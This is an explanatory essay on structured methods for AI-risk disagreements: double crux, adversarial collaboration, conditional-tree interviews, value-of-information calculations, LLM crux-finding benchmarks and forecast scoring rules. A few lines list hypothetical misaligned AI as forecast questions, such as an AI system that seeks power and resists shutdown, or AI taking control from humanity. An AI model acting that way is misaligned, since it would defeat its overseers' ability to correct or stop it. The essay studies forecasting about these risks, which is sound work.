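# Cruxes, forecasts and cost-benefit distributions in disputes about AI risk

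## What a crux, a forecast and a cost-benefit distribution are

Estimates of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold, even among people who have studied it closely. Some researchers use three tools to try to make such disagreements easier to work through. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, when anyone can check whether it did. A cost-benefit distribution assigns probabilities to the possible costs and benefits of a choice, whereas an ordinary estimate gives one best guess. Some critics think probabilities have no place in discussions of AI catastrophe.

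### A dispute over a delay

Suppose Ruth and Karl sit on a board that advises a government on AI, and a company wants to release a powerful new system. Ruth wants the government to delay the release for a year, while Karl wants it to go ahead now. From these positions alone, they seem to disagree because Ruth is cautious and Karl is impatient.

Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that many real quarrels over AI policy look like this but rest on unstated assumptions about facts. Some of the essay's quotations come from the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The writer Scott Alexander compared waiting for harm with refusing nuclear safety rules because no plant had melted down yet. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to regulation based on speculative risks, and had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late.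 Both positions depend on the factual question of whether clear signs of danger would come well before a disaster.

Ruth and Karl find that their disagreement depends on whether small incidents reliably come before large ones. Ruth would drop her demand if she learned that they do, and Karl would back the delay if he learned that they do not. This question is a crux for each of them, which makes it a double crux.

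They still do not know how far apart they are, so they put numbers on it. Ruth gives a 60% chance that a disaster would come without warning, and Karl gives 10%. They agree on the rest. If there would be no warning, the chance that this release leads to a catastrophe is 5%. If there would be a warning, it is 0.5%, because people would have time to react. These last two figures are conditional probabilities, which means each applies only if something else is true. To get an overall figure, Ruth and Karl each multiply the two conditional probabilities by the chance they give to each case and add the results. Ruth gets 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2% and Karl gets 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%, a gap that comes entirely from their disagreement about warnings.

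Neither number settles whether to delay, since that also depends on what a delay costs and what a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose the two agree on these distributions:

| | Possible values, with their chances | Most likely value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a year's delay | $10 billion (50%), $30 billion (40%), $100 billion (10%) | $10 billion | $27 billion |
| Loss if a catastrophe happens | $0.5 trillion (80%), $4 trillion (15%), $20 trillion (5%) | $0.5 trillion | $2 trillion |

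The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a year of further testing would halve the risk, Ruth gains 1.6 percentage points of safety, worth 1.6% of $2 trillion, or $32 billion. That is more than the expected cost of $27 billion, so she should vote for delay. Karl's gain is worth only $9.5 billion, so he should vote for release. If Ruth had used only the most likely values, she would have compared a gain of $8 billion with a cost of $10 billion and concluded that she should vote for release. Those values leave out the outcome with a 5% chance, which accounts for half of the expected loss. Karl could change his vote without changing his mind about warnings, because at his own probability the gain from delay exceeds its cost once the expected loss passes about $5.7 trillion.

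### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, developed double crux as a way to hold a conversation. Its own example is school uniforms. One person thinks pupils should wear them and another disagrees. They look for a second statement, such as "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes", on which they also disagree and which matters to both. If the supporter learned that it was false, she would give up on uniforms. If the opponent learned that it was true, he would accept them. Ideally the second statement is more concrete than the first and easier to check. The conversation has five steps:

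1. The two people find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, for example 60% against 90%.
2. They make it specific. They define their terms, pick a test case and, where they can, argue about an action instead of a general belief.
3. They look for double cruxes. Each lists his or her own cruxes alone, then they compare lists, and each says what it would take to change his or her mind.
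4. They check the result by imagining the answer going each way, and notice whether either of them would in fact stay put.
5. They repeat the process, often on the crux they have just found, until they reach something they can research or test.

They need not settle the original question to succeed. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, counts it as a win when both people accept the same if-then statements. Ruth and Karl have done so, since they agree on the 5% and the 0.5%, and they can now study how often accidents in other industries came with warnings. Sabien also admits that the technique rests on informal theories and has not yet been formally studied.

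Real beliefs rarely depend on a single crux, though. CFAR allows for a person with eight cruxes, any five of which would be enough, and tells the pair to say so and carry on. The method also requires both people to think that they might be wrong, assume good faith and believe that the question has a true answer.

### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration is a slower, more formal version of this conversation, in which scientists who disagree design a joint study to find what would settle their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, and in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* he traces the idea to experiments with his wife, Anne Treisman, also a psychologist. The two held different theories of one visual effect. Each accepted the other's test as fair in advance, but within minutes of seeing each result, the loser found a reason why it proved nothing.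 Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". People are poor at predicting what they will accept as an answer, so settling a crux may not end the dispute.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) later published rules meant to limit this problem. They advise the two sides to write down beforehand which results would change their minds, and to have an arbiter keep the record and control the data. Both sides must also accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.

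Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a famous experiment involving "Linda", an outspoken philosophy graduate. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought that some people misread the word "and", and that the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would eliminate the error. Kahneman thought it would not. Mellers, as arbiter, had separate groups of students estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the students estimated about 40 for the combined description and 25 for bank tellers alone, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated occupation that the students had also judged, and the estimates became 22 and 21. Kahneman proposed a version with five unrelated items, and the error returned, with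 estimates of 23 and 14. The experiments clarified when the error occurs, but the two men still disagreed about why.

That outcome is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars surveyed who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

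### Putting numbers on a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited eleven "sceptics", who gave an AI catastrophe a very low probability, and a "concerned group" of eleven, who gave it a high one. The two sides spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030.

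Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The word comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events months to a year ahead. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), about 2,800 volunteers joined it, and Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to the top sixty, roughly one in fifty. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row their scores did not fall back toward the average, as they should have if some of them had just been lucky.

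Forecasters treat a crux as a matter of degree. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts AI catastrophe at 25% and picks a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), as they must if the person's beliefs are consistent. A question's value of information is how far a person expects its answer to move their final probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the study, an imaginary forecaster sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but puts AI doom at 3% whether or not it happens. The question therefore has no value of information and is not a crux for this forecaster,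 however alarming the attack would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026, gives both conditional forecasts and distributions. In one pair of conditional forecasts, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts also saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case, which is part of the distribution around the $70 billion. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds for the first time by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The 2030 figure alone would not show that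 the experts thought a date after 2034 was as likely as one before the end of 2028.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Ruth and Karl agreed on what they meant by a catastrophe, but the published estimates use several definitions. Two of these come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast and debated long-term risks. Hadshar reports the tournament's results on AI.

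| Definition | Study | Median estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive ("extinction") | XPT, 2022 | By 2100: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| "Existential catastrophe": extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output under $1 trillion a year or fewer than 1 million people | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | By 2100, at the start: concerned group 25%, sceptics 0.1% |
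| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | XPT, 2022 | By 2100: AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| The same | LEAP, 2026 | By 2100: experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP, 2026 | By 2050: experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

The thresholds are very far apart. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, some sixteen million times the 50 deaths in the last row. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the 10% standard, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "catastrophic" for still other outcomes, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible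 harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

In the XPT, the same AI experts gave forecasts of 3% and 12% for differently defined events. A reader who sees these figures in two separate studies may think that two groups disagree. The definition may also affect which group looks more worried. In the 2022 survey, superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did, while in the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the 50-death event a somewhat higher probability than the experts did, though the two surveys had different panels and dates.

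The definitions also differ in kind. A future in which AI systems take control from humanity but billions of people live on in a working economy would not be an "existential catastrophe" under the 2023 wording. It could well be one under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% by 2120, but Hadshar warns that Ord's estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

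### Four positions

Writers on these disputes fall roughly into four camps, though many belong to more than one. Some, such as CFAR, focus on finding the crux, because people who know where they disagree can look for evidence together.

Others want everybody to state probabilities. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, since they assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state the probability they start from. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger would like a similar record for existential risks.

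A third camp replies that a probability alone is not enough to decide what to do. They ask for the whole distribution of costs and benefits for each option, which is what Ruth's vote for delay depended on.

The remaining camp holds that probabilities are the wrong tool here. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, whose title refers to the slang term for a person's probability of AI doom, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only in small part from chance. In its example, a die has a star on one face and possibly on three others. A player could reasonably put their confidence of rolling a star at one in six, because only one star is certain, and the possibility of rolling one at four in six. CSET prefers methods that report both numbers, the first as Belief and the second as Plausibility, because a single probability would hide the gap between them. *Dark Speculation*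 (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts need a list of possible harms before they can assign any probabilities, and that they cannot complete this list for the most advanced AI because nobody has yet thought of many of the risks.

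## The case for finding cruxes, and how they are measured

Ruth and Karl were lucky to find a question that would have changed both their votes. People who recommend looking for cruxes think most arguments about AI never reach one, because the participants debate questions whose answers wouldn't change anyone's view of the risk. Some evidence comes from public forecasting platforms, where users post questions and assign probabilities to the answers. In 2023 these platforms had hundreds of questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked a small group of superforecasters how much the answer to each of ten popular ones would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For two of the ten, on AI films and on language models playing chess, the expected change was zero to two decimal places.

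This is not a serious failing, because the platforms were not trying to find cruxes. Users pick questions that they enjoy or that matter in themselves, such as who will win an election. But a government that wants to know about a distant risk needs questions that can be settled soon and that bear on that risk. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of climate change. Knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would narrow the range of estimates for how many people the climate will kill or displace by 2100, though it would not settle the number. They argue that forecasting researchers have worked hard on finding accurate forecasters and combining their answers, but have put little effort into choosing what to forecast.

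### Conditional trees

Their own method for choosing questions is the conditional tree, a diagram that links a distant "ultimate question" to earlier events, with probabilities on the branches. They tried it between May 2022 and October 2023 on the question of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

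Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction, and often for the main forces that might raise or lower it. The interviewer then named a date, usually 2030, and asked which events by that date would raise the probability most. The person had to consider each event at least 10% likely. Without that rule, people would tend to name spectacular events that almost certainly will not happen, and the interviewers noticed some of this tendency even with the rule. The person picked the best event on the list, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

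Interviews seldom produced questions that a forecaster could answer. One expert, for example, described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important administrative system, perhaps by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. A team of question writers turned this into a list of events, any one of which would count if it happened in some country by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The writers dropped the requirement that the response be inadequate. They were allowed to make such changes because their job included adjusting thresholds and removing conditions that made a "yes" or a "no" almost certain.

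The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about the risk, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick judgments to make a shortlist. The same eight then spent about twenty minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated the probability of extinction, the probability that the event in the question would happen, and the probability of extinction if it did. Eleven concerned experts answered the same survey for a few of the questions, chosen at random.

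Even skilled forecasters found this hard. Their first answers often implied that extinction and the event together were more likely than extinction alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The survey software detected such answers and prompted forecasters for new ones.

### Value of information

The three numbers are enough to work out what a crux is worth to the person who gave them. Write U for the ultimate question and c for the crux. P(U) is the person's probability for U, and P(U|c) is the probability for U if c turns out true. The probability for U if c turns out false follows from the others, because the two possible estimates must average out to the present one:

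P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

The next step is to measure how big a change of mind each answer would cause. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new probability *q* from an old probability *p* is

KL(q‖p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

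The measure is zero if the probability stays the same, and it grows as the old and new probabilities move apart. It is expressed in bits. A person who thought a coin toss was 50:50 and then sees how it landed gains one bit.

The value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

The weights matter because waiting for an event that has almost no chance of happening is a poor way to learn, even if the event could change anyone's mind.

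Bits are hard to compare between people, because someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a man who puts extinction at one in a million. If his beliefs are consistent, he can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that would raise his estimate to 0.1%. They therefore divide the value of information by what the person would gain from learning the answer to U itself. That maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the person is now:

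H(U) = −P(U) × log₂P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log₂[1 − P(U)]

The result is the share of maximum value. If a crux has a share of 5%, learning its answer would, on average, remove 5% of the person's uncertainty about the ultimate question.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, the average fall in entropy once the crux has an answer. The divergence and the fall in entropy are always equal on average but can differ for a single answer. For example, somebody who goes from 20% to 35% has learned something, so the divergence is positive, but they are less certain than before, so entropy has risen. Other measures of a question's usefulness can rank the same questions differently, and some ignore how likely the crux is to happen.

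### One crux, two people

Take two invented people who consider the same crux, one of them concerned about AI and the other sceptical.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U), probability of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |
| P(c), probability that the crux comes true | 30% | 5% |
| P(U\|c), probability of catastrophe if it does | 35% | 1% |
| P(U\|not c), probability of catastrophe if it does not | 13.6% | 0.05% |
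| Divergence after a "yes" | 0.088 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Divergence after a "no" | 0.020 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| Value of information | 0.041 bits | 0.0012 bits |
| Maximum (entropy of U) | 0.722 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| Share of maximum value | 5.6% | 10.5% |

Measured in bits, the crux is worth about 34 times as much to the concerned person as to the sceptic. But as a share of the maximum, it is worth nearly twice as much to the sceptic, because a "yes" would multiply the sceptic's estimate by ten and the concerned person's by less than two. Both would call it a good crux, and it is a double crux in the usual sense.

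It would not bring them to agreement, though. They would stand at 35% and 1% after a "yes", and at 13.6% and about 0.05% after a "no". Which answer would bring them closer depends on whether you compare their estimates by difference or by ratio. A "yes" widens the difference from about 20 percentage points to 34 but cuts the ratio from 200 to 35, while a "no" narrows the difference to about 14 points but raises the ratio to nearly 260.

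McCaslin and colleagues measure this separately with the value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should fall once they know the answer. They define disagreement with the same divergence as before, which combines what each person would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. The calculation also needs a single probability for the crux. Because the two people give different ones, the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 13% for estimates of 30% and 5%.

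The concerned person and the sceptic now disagree by 1.58 bits, summed over both directions. A "yes" would raise that to 1.95 and a "no" would lower it to 1.11. Weighting these at 13% and 87% gives an average of 1.22 bits, so the value of discrimination is 0.36 bits, or 23% of the present disagreement. All of the expected fall comes from the "no", which would reduce disagreement mostly by making the concerned person less concerned. The value of discrimination can also be negative, which means the two people should expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

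Ruth and Karl are at the other extreme, where resolving a crux ends the disagreement but may do little to settle the underlying question. They disagreed only about warnings, so the answer to their crux would remove 100% of their disagreement. But the crux is worth only about 7% of the maximum to Ruth and 10% to Karl, because either answer would leave them unsure whether a catastrophe was coming.

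Neither measure reflects what people would do with the answer. On the figures that Ruth and Karl accepted, delay is better whenever the risk exceeds 2.7%. The answer to their question about warnings would move each of them either to 5%, which favours delay, or to 0.5%, which favours release. A crux that could raise Karl's estimate from 0.95% to 2% would have some value of information, but he would still vote for release.

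### What the interviews produced

The Forecasting Research Institute also used these measures in its 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had all taken part in it. Of the thirteen interview questions that received a full rating, nine scored higher than all ten popular platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025, meaning a difference this large would occur about one time in forty if the two sets were equally informative). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the scores varied so much that chance could more easily explain it (p = .10).

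The table gives the average share of maximum value for a selection of questions. Several concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, unintended by any human, and experts judge that the response has not reduced the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
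| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think a pathogen able to cause extinction is feasible and could be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
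| By 2030, an AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (platform question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The superforecasters' highest score was 6.34%, so even their best crux would remove, on average, only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty. They gave their highest scores to questions about visible harm, while the experts gave theirs to questions about whether alignment had worked. The experts expected to learn much more from the later questions (5.9% on average) than from those due by 2030 (0.63%). McCaslin and colleagues tentatively suggest that governments may be giving too much weight to AI capabilities and investment if those are the main things they monitor.

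The comparison with the platforms is somewhat biased in favor of the interviews. The researchers chose most of the interview questions from a pool of 75 because they had scored well in the quick round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Comparing the best questions from each pool would have been fairer. However, the quick ratings of the 2030 questions barely predicted the careful ones, so the interviews' advantage may have been small.

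A more serious problem is how much the averages depend on single people. The question about AI shutting people out of their money and elections averaged 3.55% among the eight superforecasters, but one of them scored it at 25%. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. In the quick round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given the question a score of 1.8%. The top score of 6.34% also depends on one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend plain averages by arguing that, in a small group, an outlier may represent a real body of opinion. That is possible, but eight people are too few to tell. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions' ratings differed significantly within either group.

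People's ratings were also unstable. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's quick and careful scores was 0.03, effectively zero. For the later questions it was 0.99, largely because one large score was about the same both times. Some of the instability may be due to changes in the wording of some questions and to the difference in time spent, which was one minute for the quick scores and twenty for the careful ones. Even so, the ranking of near-term cruxes could look quite different if the same eight people repeated the survey.

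The scores also measure each crux separately. Two cruxes with good scores may add little to each other if both are signs of the same underlying problem, and events that seem minor individually may be alarming in combination. To find out, a forecaster has to consider every combination of answers. The researchers tried this with seven superforecasters and four questions, which make sixteen combinations. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The number of combinations doubles with each added question, so testing all thirteen would have required 8,192. The remaining relationships between cruxes are therefore unknown.

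Two of the seven people in that survey also raised their overall estimate of extinction about fourfold since the previous summer, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four events had occurred. The researchers suggest that the cause may have been news from the intervening months or simply the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. In either case, these two people changed their minds for reasons that were not on the list of cruxes.

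The procedure took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and hours of each rater's time. The experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less willing to fill in the survey afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions each, and suggest that language models might do some of the work.

### Language models as crux-finders

Researchers can save labour by analysing what experts have already said instead of questioning them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) applies an automated method to interviews with supporters and critics of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It collects the main arguments on each side about extinction, jobs and human relationships, and identifies the crux of each debate. The paper concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts, their beliefs about what causes what, and their concepts of intelligence and control, and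 less in their morals. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had suggested the same after months of work. The method gives outsiders a quick overview of the debate, but it does not measure how much resolving a crux would change the speakers' views, because nobody asked them for conditional forecasts.

Dai and colleagues measured the movement directly, but on other subjects. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave eight language models up to ten news articles about each. Each model had to write one further question that would be answered within a given 30-day period. The researchers then compared the original question's betting price, which serves as the crowd's probability, in the 24 hours before and after that answer became known. A model's score is the average divergence between the two prices.

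Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits. Random timing would have scored 0.007, and picking the moment of the largest price change in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three models did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90), which suggests that newer models should do better, but the benchmark could not include the latest ones because they might have learned the outcomes in training. Receiving the answers to Opus 4.6's crux questions helped three other models forecast, reducing their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

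A case from the same benchmark shows how much a question's wording can matter. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the market price gave the chance that any of them would be returned by the end of December. Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would arrest *and charge* a suspect. When the police arrested two men on 25 October, the price moved by 0.135 bits. When the charges followed four days later, it moved by only 0.002, because it already reflected the news. In the same way, an expert's worry about AI could produce a good crux or a worthless one, depending on where the question writers set the threshold.

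Betting prices also have drawbacks as a measure. Other news may move the price on the same day, and the researchers see only the price that followed the actual answer, not the one that would have followed the opposite answer. They therefore report averages for each model and do not claim to know the value of any single crux. The method also needs an actively traded market on the ultimate question. The questions studied had all been settled by March 2026, whereas a question about extinction by 2100 could stay open for decades.

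Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a language model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times and compared the forecasts in pairs to find cruxes, meaning factual questions on which the two forecasts took different sides and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Before seeing any of the forecasts, a model listed the cruxes it expected. For a college basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one expected crux was whether free throws would prove decisive, while one crux found in the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

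To compare the two lists, the researchers pooled them, grouped together cruxes that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained items from both. Many cruxes match nothing and end up in a group alone, so some shortfall is inevitable. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels "expected" and "found" at random and counted again. If the model's expectations had been as good as a random sample of the cruxes, the real overlap would have matched the shuffled one. It was far lower:

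| | Real overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

Vagueness explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes in the basketball games, the gap shrank by about a third, but only because the overlap after shuffling fell, while the real overlap hardly changed. Reading the cruxes off a single finished forecast worked better. The overlap in the basketball games was then 18.8%, against 25.1% after shuffling, and on the Metaculus events it was no worse than chance. A single forecast still missed many of the cruxes that appeared across the full set, and Reber and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace running many forecasts for high-stakes decisions.

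The models' advance lists may still have been good. The count gives every crux the same weight, so a model might have missed a dozen trivial cruxes and named the one that mattered. The researchers have not yet tried weighting cruxes by their value of information. The models that made the predictions were also small, and on the Metaculus events the model was given only the text of the question, whereas the forecasts drew on web searches. Finally, a question on which a model's forecasts happen to vary is not quite the same as a question whose answer would change a person's mind.

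The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to find cruxes simply by asking people. The conditional-tree interviews also relied on people to say in advance what would change their minds, and Kahneman found that he and his wife were poor at that. McCaslin and colleagues propose testing this directly by asking the same forecasters for their probability of extinction again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether it has moved as they said it would.

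## The case for stating probabilities, and how forecasts are scored

McCaslin and colleagues can run that test only because their forecasters wrote down numbers. If the eight superforecasters had just called extinction "very unlikely", nobody could check in 2030 whether they had changed their minds.

Vague words can also do damage straight away. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and he approved the invasion.

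*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a dispute among intelligence analysts. Many analysts avoid numbers because they think world politics is too complex to quantify. One textbook suggests that an analyst who says 7 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 may only be reporting a stronger gut feeling. Vague words could even improve accuracy if analysts who must give a number tend to give one that is too extreme.

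Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from the IARPA contest, which 1,832 people had made on 380 questions, and grouped them into categories that match the language analysts use. Verbs such as "we judge" give two categories, levels of confidence give three, and a standard list of phrases about likelihood gives seven. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, including on questions with longer time horizons and for forecasts not close to 0% or 100%.

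These questions were about elections and nuclear tests, so the result does not show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. But using words instead of numbers would lose even more information in disputes about AI. If seven categories divide the scale equally, the lowest runs from zero to about 14%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3% would both fall in that category, despite differing by a factor of about eight.

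In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger allows that the published forecasts of experts and superforecasters might both be wrong. He wants reference probabilities so that a person in a policy debate can say "I am much less concerned than these people" and explain what the forecasters have missed. If researchers repeat the survey every year, as economists do with inflation, they can also see whether a whole field is becoming more worried.

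Stating probabilities also makes it harder to avoid admitting a mistake. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public arguments about AI rarely end in forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. When a prediction is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards that they were right.

### Scoring a forecast

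Two scores are common, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Some researchers double this score. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose one person gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 9%.

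| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.0081 | 2.41 | 0.09 |

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 9% but says 2% to sound moderate should expect their Brier score to worsen from 0.082 to 0.087 and their log score from 0.30 to 0.37. The increase in the log score is the same divergence that McCaslin and colleagues use to calculate the value of information, in different units.

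The choice of score matters most for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a one-in-a-thousand chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998, even though the second forecaster's probability was a thousand times lower. Their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for this reason, and because it penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets the worst possible Brier score but can recover on later questions, whereas the penalty on the log score is infinite. LEAP nevertheless uses the Brier score for its probability questions.

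Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, since the first mistake could be much worse. Karger and colleagues disagree, because forecasters would then have a reason to exaggerate. They want forecasters to give their honest probability and policymakers to consider the stakes afterwards. Ruth and Karl likewise kept the size of the loss separate from its probability.

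Even with a proper score, prizes that do not match it can discourage honest forecasts. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few scorers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe, since a cautious forecaster rarely comes first.

Luck is a more basic difficulty. If 9% was the right figure and the event does not happen, as is most likely, the person who said 2% still gets the better score. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes this as a layer of error on top of any measurement of skill, and the error is large for unlikely events. With independent events that each have a true chance of 9%, it would take about 270 questions before the gap between the two people's average Brier scores was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. With the log score it would take about 180, which is still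 far more independent chances of an AI catastrophe than anyone could observe.

### Questions that nobody can score

Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because no one would be left to score them if it happened. If humanity survives to 2100, the lowest forecast will get the best score, but most of the forecasters will have died by then. A forecaster who cared only about winning a prize should therefore say zero, since the prize can be collected only if humanity survives.

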